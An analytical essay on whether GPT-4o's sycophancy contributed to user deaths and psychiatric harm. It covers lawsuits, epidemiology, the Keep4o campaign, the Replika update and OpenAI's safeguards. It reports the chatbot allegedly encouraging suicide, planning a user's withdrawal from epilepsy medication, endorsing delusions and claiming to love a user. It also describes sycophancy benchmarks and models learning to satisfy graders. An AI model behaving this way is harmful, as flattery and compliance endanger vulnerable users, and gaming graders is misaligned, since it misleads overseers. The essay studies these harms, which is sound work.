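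However, a user's earlier problem doesn't rule out harm from the chatbot. Someone can start using it because they are lonely or ill and then get worse because of what it tells them. If sycophantic replies are dangerous mainly to people who are already vulnerable, most of the people they harm will have had a problem beforehand.

### What a transcript can add

The base-rate calculation concerns whether GPT-4o raised the number of deaths. A family wants to know whether GPT-4o contributed to one death, and they may not need statistics to answer that. If a pharmacist gives a customer the wrong pills and the pills poison the customer, we can establish the cause without comparing death rates across pharmacies.

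A transcript can show who first suggested something, whether the chatbot supplied a plan, and whether it discouraged the user from getting help. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* alleges that ChatGPT drew their son Adam away from people who could have supported him, while OpenAI's systems tracked his decline. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes a message that GPT-4o allegedly sent Lines on the day he attempted suicide: "This is your moment to step out, to detach". If the quotation is accurate and complete, GPT-4o encouraged Lines on the day of the attempt, which is much harder to dismiss as a coincidence than months of ordinary use.

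Even so, Lines was in a manic episode that day, and mania can lead to a suicide attempt without any chatbot. Quotations can also be selective. The Decoder reports that OpenAI accused the Raines of citing only selected excerpts and gave the court the full transcripts under seal, so the public can't check which side describes them more fairly. The log of Sam Nelson's last night was less damaging to OpenAI than his family's lawyers had said, which is a good reason to want the whole conversation.

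Families sometimes try to rule out other causes. Mathias Habib had no history of mental health problems, and a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death, according to Tech Justice Law (2026). This makes ChatGPT a more plausible cause than it would be for someone with a long psychiatric history. The evidence is still fairly weak, because teenagers often hide their distress and he died after OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o from the app.

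### The causal chain in Gordon's case and in Wan's

In his notes, Gordon asked his family to read his last long conversation with ChatGPT, which suggests that he thought it mattered. This request and the chatbot's approving replies about death are good reasons to believe that the conversation influenced him. But he made the final decision himself, and no physical evidence can show how much the chatbot contributed to it. He had also been through a final break-up and was seeing a psychiatrist. Even without GPT-4o, a man in his position would have had a much higher risk of suicide than the general rate of 14 per 100,000.

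The steps in Wan's case are easier to check. IBTimes UK reports that, according to the complaint, ChatGPT drew up a schedule that took her from her full dose to nothing in roughly 25 days. The low level of the drug in her blood shows that she had cut her dose. Her symptoms returned, as doctors would expect, and uncontrolled seizures are the main known risk factor for sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

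Her death could still have been a coincidence, because such deaths also happen to people who take their medication. The usual estimate is about one a year for every 1,000 adults with epilepsy. Roughly 1% of adults have epilepsy, so 100,000 GPT-4o users would include about 1,000 of them, and 800,000 would include about 8,000. If the model had no effect, the expected number of these deaths over six months would be between 0.5 and 4, so one among GPT-4o's users is unremarkable.

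The timing makes coincidence unlikely. At one death per 1,000 people a year, the chance of a given person dying in a particular four-week period is about 1 in 13,000. Wan's risk was higher because she still had a few seizures a month on lamotrigine. Studies of people whose epilepsy is severe enough for surgery have found rates of up to about nine deaths per 1,000 people a year. At that rate, the chance would be about 1 in 1,400.

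These odds aren't the probability that the chatbot didn't cause Wan's death. Among thousands of users with epilepsy, a few might cut their medication and die soon afterwards for unrelated reasons, and reporters and lawyers would find those cases. It is better to estimate how much stopping the drug raised her risk. If it made death five times as likely, four out of five deaths in her situation would not have happened if the patients had kept taking the drug. Nobody knows the multiple for Wan, but it is probably well above two for a drug that was clearly controlling her seizures.

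The link between stopping the drug and her death is therefore fairly strong. The chatbot's link to her decision to stop is a little weaker, because she raised the idea herself and had a strong reason to stop. But she repeatedly expressed fear about the plan, and near the end she asked about taking some of her medication again. A firm "yes, and call your doctor today" would probably have changed what she did.

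It is less certain whether GPT-5 would have given that answer. If the newer model would have said much the same thing, the older one can have caused a death even though the user's choice of it made no difference. Replaying Wan's messages to the GPT-5 models of January 2026 and Gordon's to the October version would help, but no such test appears to have been published. In the clinicians' comparison that OpenAI published, the newer model gave about half as many undesirable replies about suicide. This makes it more likely that GPT-5 would have answered Gordon better, but doesn't prove it.

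### What health records show so far

Very little research on chatbots examines how often illness occurs in different groups and why. Psychiatrists at Aarhus University in Denmark searched the records of almost 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use may have harmed them, most often by reinforcing delusions.

The Danish search shows that doctors were seeing the problem in their own patients, independently of lawyers and reporters. But the count of 38 doesn't give a reliable rate. Doctors record chatbot use only if the patient mentions it or they think to ask, so the search probably missed many cases. It also can't show that these patients would have been better without a chatbot, and medical notes seldom identify the model. The search therefore gives no estimate of the added risk from GPT-4o.

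The most useful next step would be to compare psychiatric admissions between people who used GPT-4o and similar people who used GPT-5. If one user in 1,000 went to hospital with psychosis or mania each year (an invented rate), there would be 50 admissions among 100,000 users over six months. If GPT-4o raised the rate by half, there would be 75, well outside the range that chance usually produces. Suicide is too rare to be a good first measure, because a rise of the same proportion, from 7 deaths to 10 or 11, could not be distinguished from chance.

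### Using OpenAI's own changes as an experiment

OpenAI changed who could use which model in April 2025, August 2025 and February 2026. Users did not control these changes, so researchers could treat them as natural experiments, comparing the people affected with those who were not. No study appears to have used any of these dates to measure harm.

The public release of HH in April is the least useful evidence, because nearly everyone got the new version within two days and lost it within a week. The A/B test before the release is much better. OpenAI had assigned users to different versions, presumably at random, so it could check how many in each group later showed signs of mania or suicidal intent. If 100,000 people had used each version, and 70 in one group and 105 in the other showed signs of psychosis or mania, that would be reasonably good evidence of harm. But OpenAI hasn't said how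 many people were in the test, and the participants used HH only briefly.

In August, free users lost GPT-4o for good, while paying users got it back within days. Researchers could compare changes in the two groups, but GPT-5 arrived at the same time, and most paying users never went back to GPT-4o. Averaging across all paying users would therefore dilute any effect on those who did.

The removal of GPT-4o in February 2026 allows a clearer comparison. Researchers could match subscribers who still chose GPT-4o in January with GPT-5 users of similar age, past use and signs of distress, then measure psychiatric emergencies in both groups before and after the removal. If the rate fell from 12 to 9 per 10,000 among the GPT-4o users and from 8 to 7 among the others, the extra fall of 2 per 10,000 would be the estimated effect of losing the model. The GPT-4o users in this example started with a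 higher rate, perhaps because of selection, but a constant difference between the groups cancels out because the method compares changes.

Removing GPT-4o upset people who were attached to it, so emergencies might rise for a few weeks and then fall, which would make an early measurement misleading. Some users kept using GPT-4o through the API or switched to another company's chatbot. Researchers would need to follow users for many months and ask what they used instead.

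OpenAI's practice of redirecting sensitive messages from GPT-4o to GPT-5 Instant may allow an even better test. Systems that detect such messages usually give each one a score and act when the score passes a threshold. If OpenAI's system worked this way, GPT-4o answered messages just below the threshold, and GPT-5 Instant answered almost identical messages just above it. A study could compare the users who sent them. Both groups would have chosen GPT-4o and would be about equally distressed, which would remove most of the selection problem. But the groups might differ only in which model wrote a few of their replies, so the study would need a very large number of users to detect any effect on emergencies.

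All of these designs need two kinds of data that nobody has yet combined. OpenAI has records of which model wrote each reply, whether the user selected it and how they had used ChatGPT before. Hospitals and death registries record what happened to people afterwards. OpenAI's records alone aren't enough, because users who die and users who cancel their subscriptions both stop sending messages. The two kinds of data would be easiest to link in countries with national health registers, such as Denmark, with users' consent or under strict privacy controls.

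### How proof in court differs

Statistical causation is about whether more people are harmed with GPT-4o than would be without it. A civil court only has to decide whether the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused one particular person's harm. In California, the conduct must generally have been a substantial factor, meaning more than a remote or trivial one, but it doesn't have to be the only cause or even the main one.

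The two standards can give different answers. If GPT-4o doubled its users' risk of suicide, it would have caused half of the suicides among them, so without other evidence there would be a 50% chance that it caused any particular one. If it raised the risk by half, it would have caused a third of them. That would be a serious public danger, but judging from the statistics alone, it probably wouldn't have caused any given death. A family with a damning transcript could still win its case. It could also win if no study ever found a higher suicide rate, because a chatbot might cause some suicides and prevent about as many others.

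Earlier illness doesn't automatically defeat a claim. Courts generally hold a defendant responsible for making a vulnerable person worse, even if a healthier person would have been unharmed. Suicide cases are harder because courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own independent act, which can relieve the defendant of responsibility unless the suicide was foreseeable or an exception applies.

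Some families have tried to get around this with criminal law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises a November 2025 motion covering eight lawsuits, four of which allege that OpenAI violated California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. Showing that a company broke such a law can help prove negligence, but the family must still show that the violation led to the death. Field's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the complaint over Wan's death uses a similar idea, alleging that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence.

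### OpenAI's defences

OpenAI's fullest public answer on causation is in the Raine case. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company told the court that a full reading of Adam Raine's chats shows that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". The company points to his earlier suicidal thoughts, applying the reverse-causation argument to one person. This is a good reason to doubt that ChatGPT started those thoughts, but not to think that its later replies had no effect on whether he acted on them.

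OpenAI also argues that, to the extent anything can be called a cause, Raine's misuse of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm (the opening of the argument is quoted in 1001rss, *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*). The company points out that he disguised his intentions and that its terms forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Raine for using the chatbot "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Claims Journal (2025). Edelson seems right at least that such use was foreseeable, because a company that trains its chatbot to recognise suicidal users knows that some people will talk to it about suicide, whatever its terms forbid.

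Other defences could succeed without any finding on causation. OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, which would put it outside the stricter rules of product liability (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). AI companies may also invoke the First Amendment, which protects speech, or Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) considers the Section 230 defence very unlikely to work, because the families are suing over the chatbot's design.

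A California law bars AI companies from defending themselves by claiming that a chatbot caused harm autonomously. Nelson's parents cite the law in their complaint, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026). They still have to prove that ChatGPT harmed him.

### What the courts have decided

No court has yet ruled on whether ChatGPT caused anyone's death. On 30 January 2026, San Francisco judge Stephen Murphy brought 13 lawsuits against OpenAI together in one proceeding, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). (The Volokh Conspiracy and National Law Review report 12.) San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) lists Allan Brooks's case among them. Coordination lets one judge handle evidence and legal questions that the cases share, but it does not decide whether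 the claims are true.

The San Francisco Focal reports that by 1 December the proceeding had grown to 33 lawsuits, now before Judge Ethan Schulman. Wan's case is joining it. Lawyers had told the court early on that they intended to file new cases, as OpenAI noted, and publicity brings in families who hadn't thought of suing, so the increase isn't evidence that ChatGPT was harming more people. No trial date seems to have been announced.

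A federal judge, Richard Seeborg, ruled on 13 April that the lawsuit brought by Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate could continue alongside the state case over the death of his mother, Suzanne Adams. OpenAI had wanted him to dismiss it because the two cases overlap. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, Seeborg wrote that whether the model encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused her son's suicide. The ruling is procedural, but the distinction is sound because the same conversations could be a substantial cause of one death and not of the other.

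The lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death went further than most before it settled, but legal commentators disagree about what it established. National Law Review says the judge treated Character.AI's chatbot as a product for claims about its design. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, says that question is still open. Either way, the judge decided only whether the case could proceed, and nobody tested the evidence on causation. Mondaq also cites a New York case in which a federal court dismissed claims of gambling addiction because the state's product liability law requires a physical injury. A similar rule elsewhere would be a problem for people who, like Brooks, suffered delusions and financial loss but no bodily harm.

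State governments are also suing OpenAI. Florida sued the company and Sam Altman personally on 1 June 2026, and the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses them of deceptive trade practices and creating a public nuisance. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued separately on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), these eight states mainly claim that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful. They also cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company was trying to make users dependent.

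To win on deception, a state generally has to prove that OpenAI misled consumers, but not that GPT-4o caused a particular death. These cases might therefore end in large penalties without settling whether the model caused harm. They could still help answer that question, because states can demand internal records, including any that show how people who chose GPT-4o fared compared with people who moved to GPT-5.

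## What did users gain from GPT-4o, and what did its removal cost them?

The lawsuits contain almost nothing about people GPT-4o helped, because those people had no reason to sue. Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer in Arizona, says the model talked him out of a suicide attempt one night in April 2025, the month Adam Raine died. According to To Vima, he also credits it with helping him manage chronic pain and inspiring him to repair his relationship with his parents. He cried when he learned OpenAI would withdraw it.

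Nobody can know what Estrella would have done that night without a chatbot or with a different one, and the same uncertainty applies to Austin Gordon. If a family's account can be evidence that GPT-4o contributed to a death, Estrella's account is evidence that it may have prevented one.

### What the campaigners said

Three researchers have analysed posts from Keep4o, the user campaign against GPT-4o's withdrawal. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied the first protest using 1,482 English posts from 381 X accounts, published between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two people read every post and labelled it using ten categories. About 27% of posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. More than half of the posts fitted none of the categories, and attachment appeared in about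 two-thirds of the rest.

For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts, covering August 2025 to March 2026. Wu used GPT-4o mini to sort the posts into categories. About 22,900 posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes to it, and each post could count under two headings.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
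|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Conversational style and quality of replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No adequate replacement | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personal help with work, study and daily life | 11% |

These percentages are rough. Only one person has independently labelled a sample of 200 posts, and their labels matched the AI models' moderately well. The campaign's own case file, by #Keep4o Community (2026), cites an earlier analysis of the same 61,846 posts. Relationships were also the most common reason in that analysis, at 36%, but the share citing the lack of a replacement was 18% instead of 28%. The leading reason seems fairly secure, but the others depend a good deal on how the researcher defines them.

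Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, compared 74 Japanese posts with 76 English ones from 8 and 9 August 2025. Attachment was the main subject of 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Naito attributes the gap to a Japanese tendency to think of oneself in terms of relationships with others. The gap is too large to be chance, but Naito didn't adjust for possible differences between the two groups in age or in how they used ChatGPT. Also, nearly a third of the English posts were jokes or remarks that fitted no category.

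All three researchers studied people who had chosen to post about losing GPT-4o, so their work shows what these people cared about, but not how many of the model's users felt the same way.

### Work, companionship, accessibility and choice

Some people had built their work around GPT-4o, learning its quirks and developing prompts that suited it. One user whom Lai quotes called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business". People can avoid much of this disruption if they can test a replacement while they still have the original. OpenAI gave them no time to do this in August 2025. By February 2026, subscribers had been able to use GPT-5 alongside GPT-4o for six months, so the second removal should have disrupted their work less.

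More time is less useful to someone who has lost a companion. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one user wrote, meaning that the companion existed only in that model. TechRadar's *I'm losing one of the most important people in my life* describes Mimi, who created a companion called Nova with GPT-4o and said the model had saved her life. Six people told reporters for The Guardian's *OpenAI retired its most seductive chatbot* (2026) that their companions had improved their lives. All six knew they weren't talking to a person. One, Michael, is married with a daughter and regarded the chatbot as a platonic friend that had helped him write about surviving child abuse.

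Disabled and neurodivergent users gave a different reason. Duchesne and Xu (2025), in *GPT-4o Community Impact Survey*, asked 78 autistic users how the model helped. Of these, 87% said they could communicate naturally with it, without "translating", and 54% said its predictable manner made conversations less tiring. The American Foundation for the Blind's *The AI Quagmire* (2026), which draws on a survey of 1,070 AI users with disabilities, notes that AI may be especially helpful for turning pictures or audio into text. Newer models can do that too, but someone who relies on a chatbot's familiar manner may be worse off with a more capable model that behaves differently. Even GPT-4o was not consistently predictable, since OpenAI changed its manner several times in early 2025.

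Other campaigners objected mainly to having no say. Lai found demands about rights in 15% of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice, but in 52% of the 31 posts that used words like "forced" or "imposed". Expressions of grief didn't show a similar increase. The sample is small, and people who complain of being forced are likely to mention their rights anyway. However, Wu found that among posts that demanded something, slightly more called for OpenAI to explain itself and take responsibility (46%) than for access (42%). OpenAI could probably have avoided some of the anger by consulting users and giving them more notice, even if it had still removed the model.

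### How good is the evidence that it helped?

The campaign's main evidence of benefit is Duchesne and Xu's survey of 645 people in December 2025. Of the respondents with a disability or health condition who had used GPT-4o, 65% called it a significant or essential aid. On a ten-point scale, current users with such conditions rated their lives with the model about four points higher than their lives before it.

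Duchesne and Xu disclose that they belong to the Keep4o campaign. They recruited people for their survey through its hashtag and a Reddit forum for complaints about ChatGPT. Their sample included 421 current GPT-4o users, or roughly 0.4% of the model's daily users if there were about 100,000. The survey could have produced the same results whether GPT-4o had transformed the lives of 1% of its users or nearly all of them.

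Duchesne and Xu also say that the size of the effect is comparable to that of antidepressants, which is misleading. Their figure of 8.4% measures how closely people's reported improvement matched their reported reliance on GPT-4o. Someone who calls the model essential will tend to say that it improved their life. Antidepressant trials compare a drug with a placebo, but Duchesne and Xu had no comparison group.

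The answers about the period after 7 August are even harder to interpret. Respondents with conditions said their lives had got worse by about four points since then, which cancelled the whole improvement, yet they still had GPT-4o when they answered. OpenAI's practice of redirecting sensitive messages to another model may have caused some of the decline, as 47% of current users said it had deprived them of necessary support at a critical moment. But anger at OpenAI may also have lowered their ratings. In a follow-up survey, all 80 people who had tried GPT-5.2 as a replacement said it didn't meet their needs. Such agreement among people with different conditions suggests that loyalty to the campaign affected some answers.

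Studies by OpenAI and MIT linked heavy use to worse wellbeing, but as Duchesne and Xu rightly point out, neither measured how people were doing before they first used AI. A heavy user could be lonelier than average and still be less lonely than they were without a chatbot. Duchesne and Xu's own survey can't settle this, because respondents were recalling their earlier lives after they had already decided that GPT-4o helped.

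Independent experiments support a short-term benefit from companion chatbots in general. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews research in which talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or talking to a task-based AI assistant. The relief came from feeling heard. It was temporary, but about as large as the relief from talking to a stranger. In another experiment in the review, texting a chatbot every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen person. The human partners had a slight advantage, because participants had briefly met them face to face.

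The longer-term findings are less encouraging. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to less contact with other people and, through that, to lower wellbeing. According to research reviewed in *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026), heavy and emotionally dependent use can worsen loneliness, particularly for people with little human support. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) describes a similar link for people who use such chatbots intensively and confide in them often. Loneliness could instead be causing the heavy use in these studies. But the people who benefit most from a single conversation may also be those most at risk from relying on the chatbot over the long term.

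*The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, argues that the same system can intensify a user's existing emotional state, good or bad. This could explain the mixed findings. If the paper is right, the warmth that helped Estrella could have been dangerous for Gordon. Interviews can't establish the amplifying effect, but it fits the accounts of both benefit and harm better than the view that GPT-4o was simply good or bad for people.

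None of this research tests whether GPT-4o helped people more than its successor would have, which is the relevant benefit when a company decides whether to keep an older model. The evidence for that benefit comes almost entirely from users' own accounts. These accounts still deserve weight, because a model can match GPT-4o's empathy score in a scripted test and still feel wrong to someone who has talked with GPT-4o every day for a year.

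### What happened when Replika changed

The best evidence on what users lose when a company removes something they love comes from Replika, a companion app. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexually inappropriate content. Replika then removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, for users everywhere, and companions that had flirted with users began answering "let's change the subject".

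De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. After the update, negative posts rose from about 23 to 141 a day. Posts containing phrases associated with mental health problems, such as "I feel alone", rose from 4 to 63 in total, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of posts. Moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

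The fivefold rise in the share of such posts is good evidence that the change distressed people, but it doesn't show how many became ill. Even if 63 different people wrote the 63 posts, they would be under 2% of the 3,784 people who posted. Distressed users also had more reason to post than contented ones. When the researchers read 100 posts about serious mental health effects, only 34 clearly described such struggles, though in 32 the user blamed them on changes to their Replika. The data end in February, so they can't show how long the distress lasted.

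De Freitas and colleagues also asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine that an update had made their companion cold and uninterested. On a scale of 0 to 100, their average rating of how much they would mourn was 51. The average was 39 when the company offered to restore the old companion, and 8 when nothing had changed and there was no such offer. The offer therefore reduced the imagined grief by about a quarter.

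Replika gave long-standing users that option in March 2023, and OpenAI likewise restored GPT-4o for subscribers in August 2025. The experiment suggests that restoring access in this way spares people some distress. It can't show whether they are better off months later, because it measured only how they expected to feel about the change.

Users can feel a loss even when a model improves. In another experiment with 302 users, those who imagined that their companion had become better at understanding language expected to mourn slightly more than those who imagined it had stayed the same. Even if OpenAI's safer models were better by every measure it uses, they could still upset people who were attached to GPT-4o.

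### Distress after OpenAI removed GPT-4o

There is no comparable analysis of mental health before and after either removal of GPT-4o. The nearest figure is from Duchesne and Xu, who found that 70% of current users reported negative effects on their sleep, stress or wellbeing since August 2025. That period includes the redirecting of sensitive messages in the autumn as well as the few days without the model. The figure also has the same sampling problem as the rest of the survey.

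More than 20,000 people had signed petitions by the time GPT-4o was removed in February. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, expected that emotionally stable users would probably be fine but that others might grieve as they would for a friend. To Vima quotes Anina Lampret, a former family therapist who has an AI companion herself and feared that the loss could lead to suicides. Nobody has published data on whether it did.

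Etienne Brisson, who runs the Human Line Project, told the Guardian that people had begun contacting the group because they felt they had been made dependent on GPT-4o and then lost it. Their distress came from both the model's removal and the attachment it had encouraged. Michael, who had joined a support group for people losing their companions, found some other members' attachment "very, very unhealthy".

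Removing a model may become more painful the longer a company waits. Naito argues that once users are attached, even changes made for their safety can feel like the loss of a companion. OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August, which gave some people time to adjust, and it said that traffic to the model had dwindled by January. But those who kept using it had six more months to become attached.

### Where users went

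Some campaigners turned to the API, through which OpenAI still offers versions of GPT-4o. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that others were using it to set up their own versions on their computers and to train imitations on GPT-4o's replies. Others tried Claude, Gemini or Grok, but Wu found that alternatives were the main subject of only 2% of posts. Lai suggests that people who thought of their companion as inseparable from the model saw no point in switching to another.

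People who move their companions often find something missing. In *When AI Companions Disappear*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied discussions on the Chinese platform RedNote after new rules on humanlike chatbots led several companies to restrict or withdraw their companions. Some users saved their conversations and rebuilt their companions elsewhere, but the records didn't necessarily restore shared memories or a familiar way of talking. Running a companion on their own computers gave users more control, but many lacked the equipment and skills to do it.

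These substitutes can have weaker safeguards than ChatGPT. GPT-4o behaved worse through the API, perhaps partly because OpenAI doesn't redirect sensitive messages there. An imitation trained on GPT-4o's replies could copy its tendency to flatter, and would have no protection for a user in crisis unless its builder added some.

These accounts don't describe anyone coming to harm with a substitute. That is weak evidence that substitutes are safe, because Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote three days before the February removal, and harm from a homemade chatbot would rarely reach a court or a newspaper.

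Still, substitutes would have to be both dangerous and popular to cancel out the benefit of removing GPT-4o. In the *DelusionEval* tests, GPT-4o endorsed a delusion in 36.7% of replies, GPT-5.4 in 1.2% and Grok 4.20 in 62.3%. Suppose that everyone who lost GPT-4o moved to one of the other two, and that a share *g* chose Grok. The average rate would then be

1.2% + *g* × 61.1%,

which exceeds GPT-4o's 36.7% only when *g* is above 58%. If a fifth of users chose Grok, the average would be about 13%. The removal would have helped on average, but that fifth would be in more danger than before.

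### Should adults have been free to keep it?

OpenAI's staff argued about this question five years before they tried to withdraw GPT-4o. In 2020 the companion app Replika was using OpenAI's technology, and many of its users had fallen in love with their AI companions. When the app began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal tendencies, according to Steven Adler, who then worked on safety and policy research at OpenAI and later spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

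Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested how OpenAI's model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. It sometimes answered with disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger and some colleagues thought it was risky to let Replika use the technology, while others argued that adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. Replika and OpenAI eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. Krueger later said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

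The two sides were partly answering different questions. Krueger's tests showed that the model was unfit to advise people in crisis. That is a reason to fix it or keep it away from them, but it doesn't show that adults shouldn't have AI companions. The argument for freedom didn't justify offering a model that responded dangerously to someone with an eating disorder.

Keep4o campaigners make the same case for freedom. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote in a post that Lai quotes. Adults are allowed to drink, climb mountains and stay in bad relationships, and most of GPT-4o's users don't appear to have come to serious harm. In Duchesne and Xu's follow-up survey, 94% of disabled users said they would sign a waiver taking responsibility for their use. Dependence also isn't always a problem, since an autistic person who uses a chatbot to prepare for difficult conversations may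 be more independent because of it.

One reply is that the model's design produced users' attachment to it. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' preferences, and the model told Gordon that it loved him in a way that GPT-5 didn't. Keeman and Keeman cite a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. On this view, the protests are partly an effect of the product, so they aren't independent evidence that people should keep it.

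This reply is right about Gordon but too broad as a general rule. People also become attached to friends because those friends are kind to them, and we don't dismiss friendships for that reason. If every protest counted as a sign of manipulation, no user could ever show that a model had helped them. Better tests are whether the attachment depends on something false, and whether the user would still want the model after learning how it works. Gordon's attachment fails the first test because it depended on GPT-4o's claim to love him. Michael's seems to pass both, since he knew what he was talking to and could explain how it had helped him write.

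A company can't easily apply these tests to everyone who selects a model from a menu. A waiver wouldn't replace them, because a person in a manic episode could sign one as readily as Michael could. A waiver also couldn't protect someone like Suzanne Adams, who never used ChatGPT. These are good reasons to limit access even if most users can judge for themselves.

The right to choose among available chatbots doesn't oblige a company to keep offering a particular one, but it gives users a stronger claim to honest information and enough time to prepare. On a livestream in late October 2025, Sam Altman said that GPT-4o was harming some users but would stay available to paying adults for the time being. According to the campaign's case file, he also said that OpenAI had "no plans to sunset 4o". Three months later, the company gave users fifteen days' notice of the model's removal.

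## Can a company follow user preferences without the harm?

A company can follow many user preferences without adding much danger, especially preferences about tone. But no single safeguard covers all three kinds of deference, and companies have published little about how well most of their safeguards work. The best evidence concerns warmth, which researchers have partly separated from sycophancy.

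### Sycophancy tests that can block a release

Until April 2025, the safety tests that could stop an OpenAI launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. After releasing a sycophantic update that month, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and would block a launch over behaviour problems such as deception or a bad personality, even if A/B test results were good. This limits how far training defers to user preferences, because OpenAI can reject a version that users like.

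GPT-5 came out three months later and flattered users much less than GPT-4o. This is only weak evidence that the tests work, because OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 against sycophancy, so the tests may have had little to block.

Newer models still give way under pressure. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models by having a simulated user press them for agreement or praise over five messages. With ordinary instructions, the models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of conversations. The researchers favoured difficult scenarios, so everyday rates are probably lower. Of the failures that their AI grader cited, 94% came after the first reply, so a release test made of single messages would miss most of them.

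A company can also make a test unreliable by training on it. Pulipaka and colleagues warn that a model trained to satisfy their grader could learn how the grader applies the rules without becoming less sycophantic. OpenAI had a similar problem with HH and thumbs feedback.

### Asking users later

A company could rely less on instant ratings by giving more weight to how people feel about a conversation weeks later. Someone who gave a thumbs-up to a harsh message drafted by a chatbot might rate it lower after losing a friend over it.

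There is only indirect evidence on whether asking users for ratings later would reduce the harm. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking chatbots lost much of their extra appeal, so later ratings would have favoured them less. Anthropic's data suggest that later ratings would catch some advice that users came to regret but miss many delusions. They would also leave out anyone who had died or stopped using the product.

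OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a test of this method. Its spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company treats return visits as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful. Return visits cover a longer period than a thumbs-up, but Michael Lines returned to ChatGPT almost daily during a manic episode.

### Redirecting sensitive conversations

OpenAI began redirecting sensitive messages in September 2025, at first to its reasoning models and from October to GPT-5 Instant. This overrides a user's choice of model only at the moments that seem most dangerous, so a subscriber could keep using GPT-4o for everything else.

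The benefit of redirecting dangerous messages to a newer model depends on what share of them the system detects. In the clinicians' comparison that OpenAI published, the newer model gave 52% fewer undesirable replies about self-harm and suicide than GPT-4o. If the system detects a share *d* of such messages, redirecting them would reduce undesirable replies by about 52% × *d*, which is 42% if it detects four-fifths of them and 16% if it detects three-tenths. OpenAI hasn't published the real share.

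A system that looks for acute distress could easily miss a case like Bowen Wan's. Many of her messages were practical questions about doses and symptoms, and the danger came from a plan ChatGPT had drawn up over several weeks. Either OpenAI didn't redirect most of these messages to the newer model, or that model also answered some of them badly.

According to Keegan's *OpenAI shuttering 4o model due to sycophancy that was hard to control*, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o because it couldn't control the model's potentially dangerous effects and wanted people on safer models. If so, the company had concluded that redirecting messages wasn't enough.

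Redirection also has a drawback for people who deliberately chose GPT-4o. OpenAI said ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked, but someone who didn't ask might only notice that a familiar companion had turned cold at a bad moment. Showing users a notice when the model changes would be more honest, though it might also feel like a rejection.

### Age prediction

In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec. Under these, ChatGPT should refuse to take part in self-harm, substance misuse or efforts to conceal harm, and should encourage teenagers to involve a trusted adult. The next month, OpenAI began rolling out a system that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 and, if so, adds protections. The system limits how much ChatGPT defers to teenagers while leaving adults more freedom.

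Some adults complained that the system had identified them as teenagers, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. If it flagged fewer people, there would be fewer of these complaints, but it would miss more teenagers.

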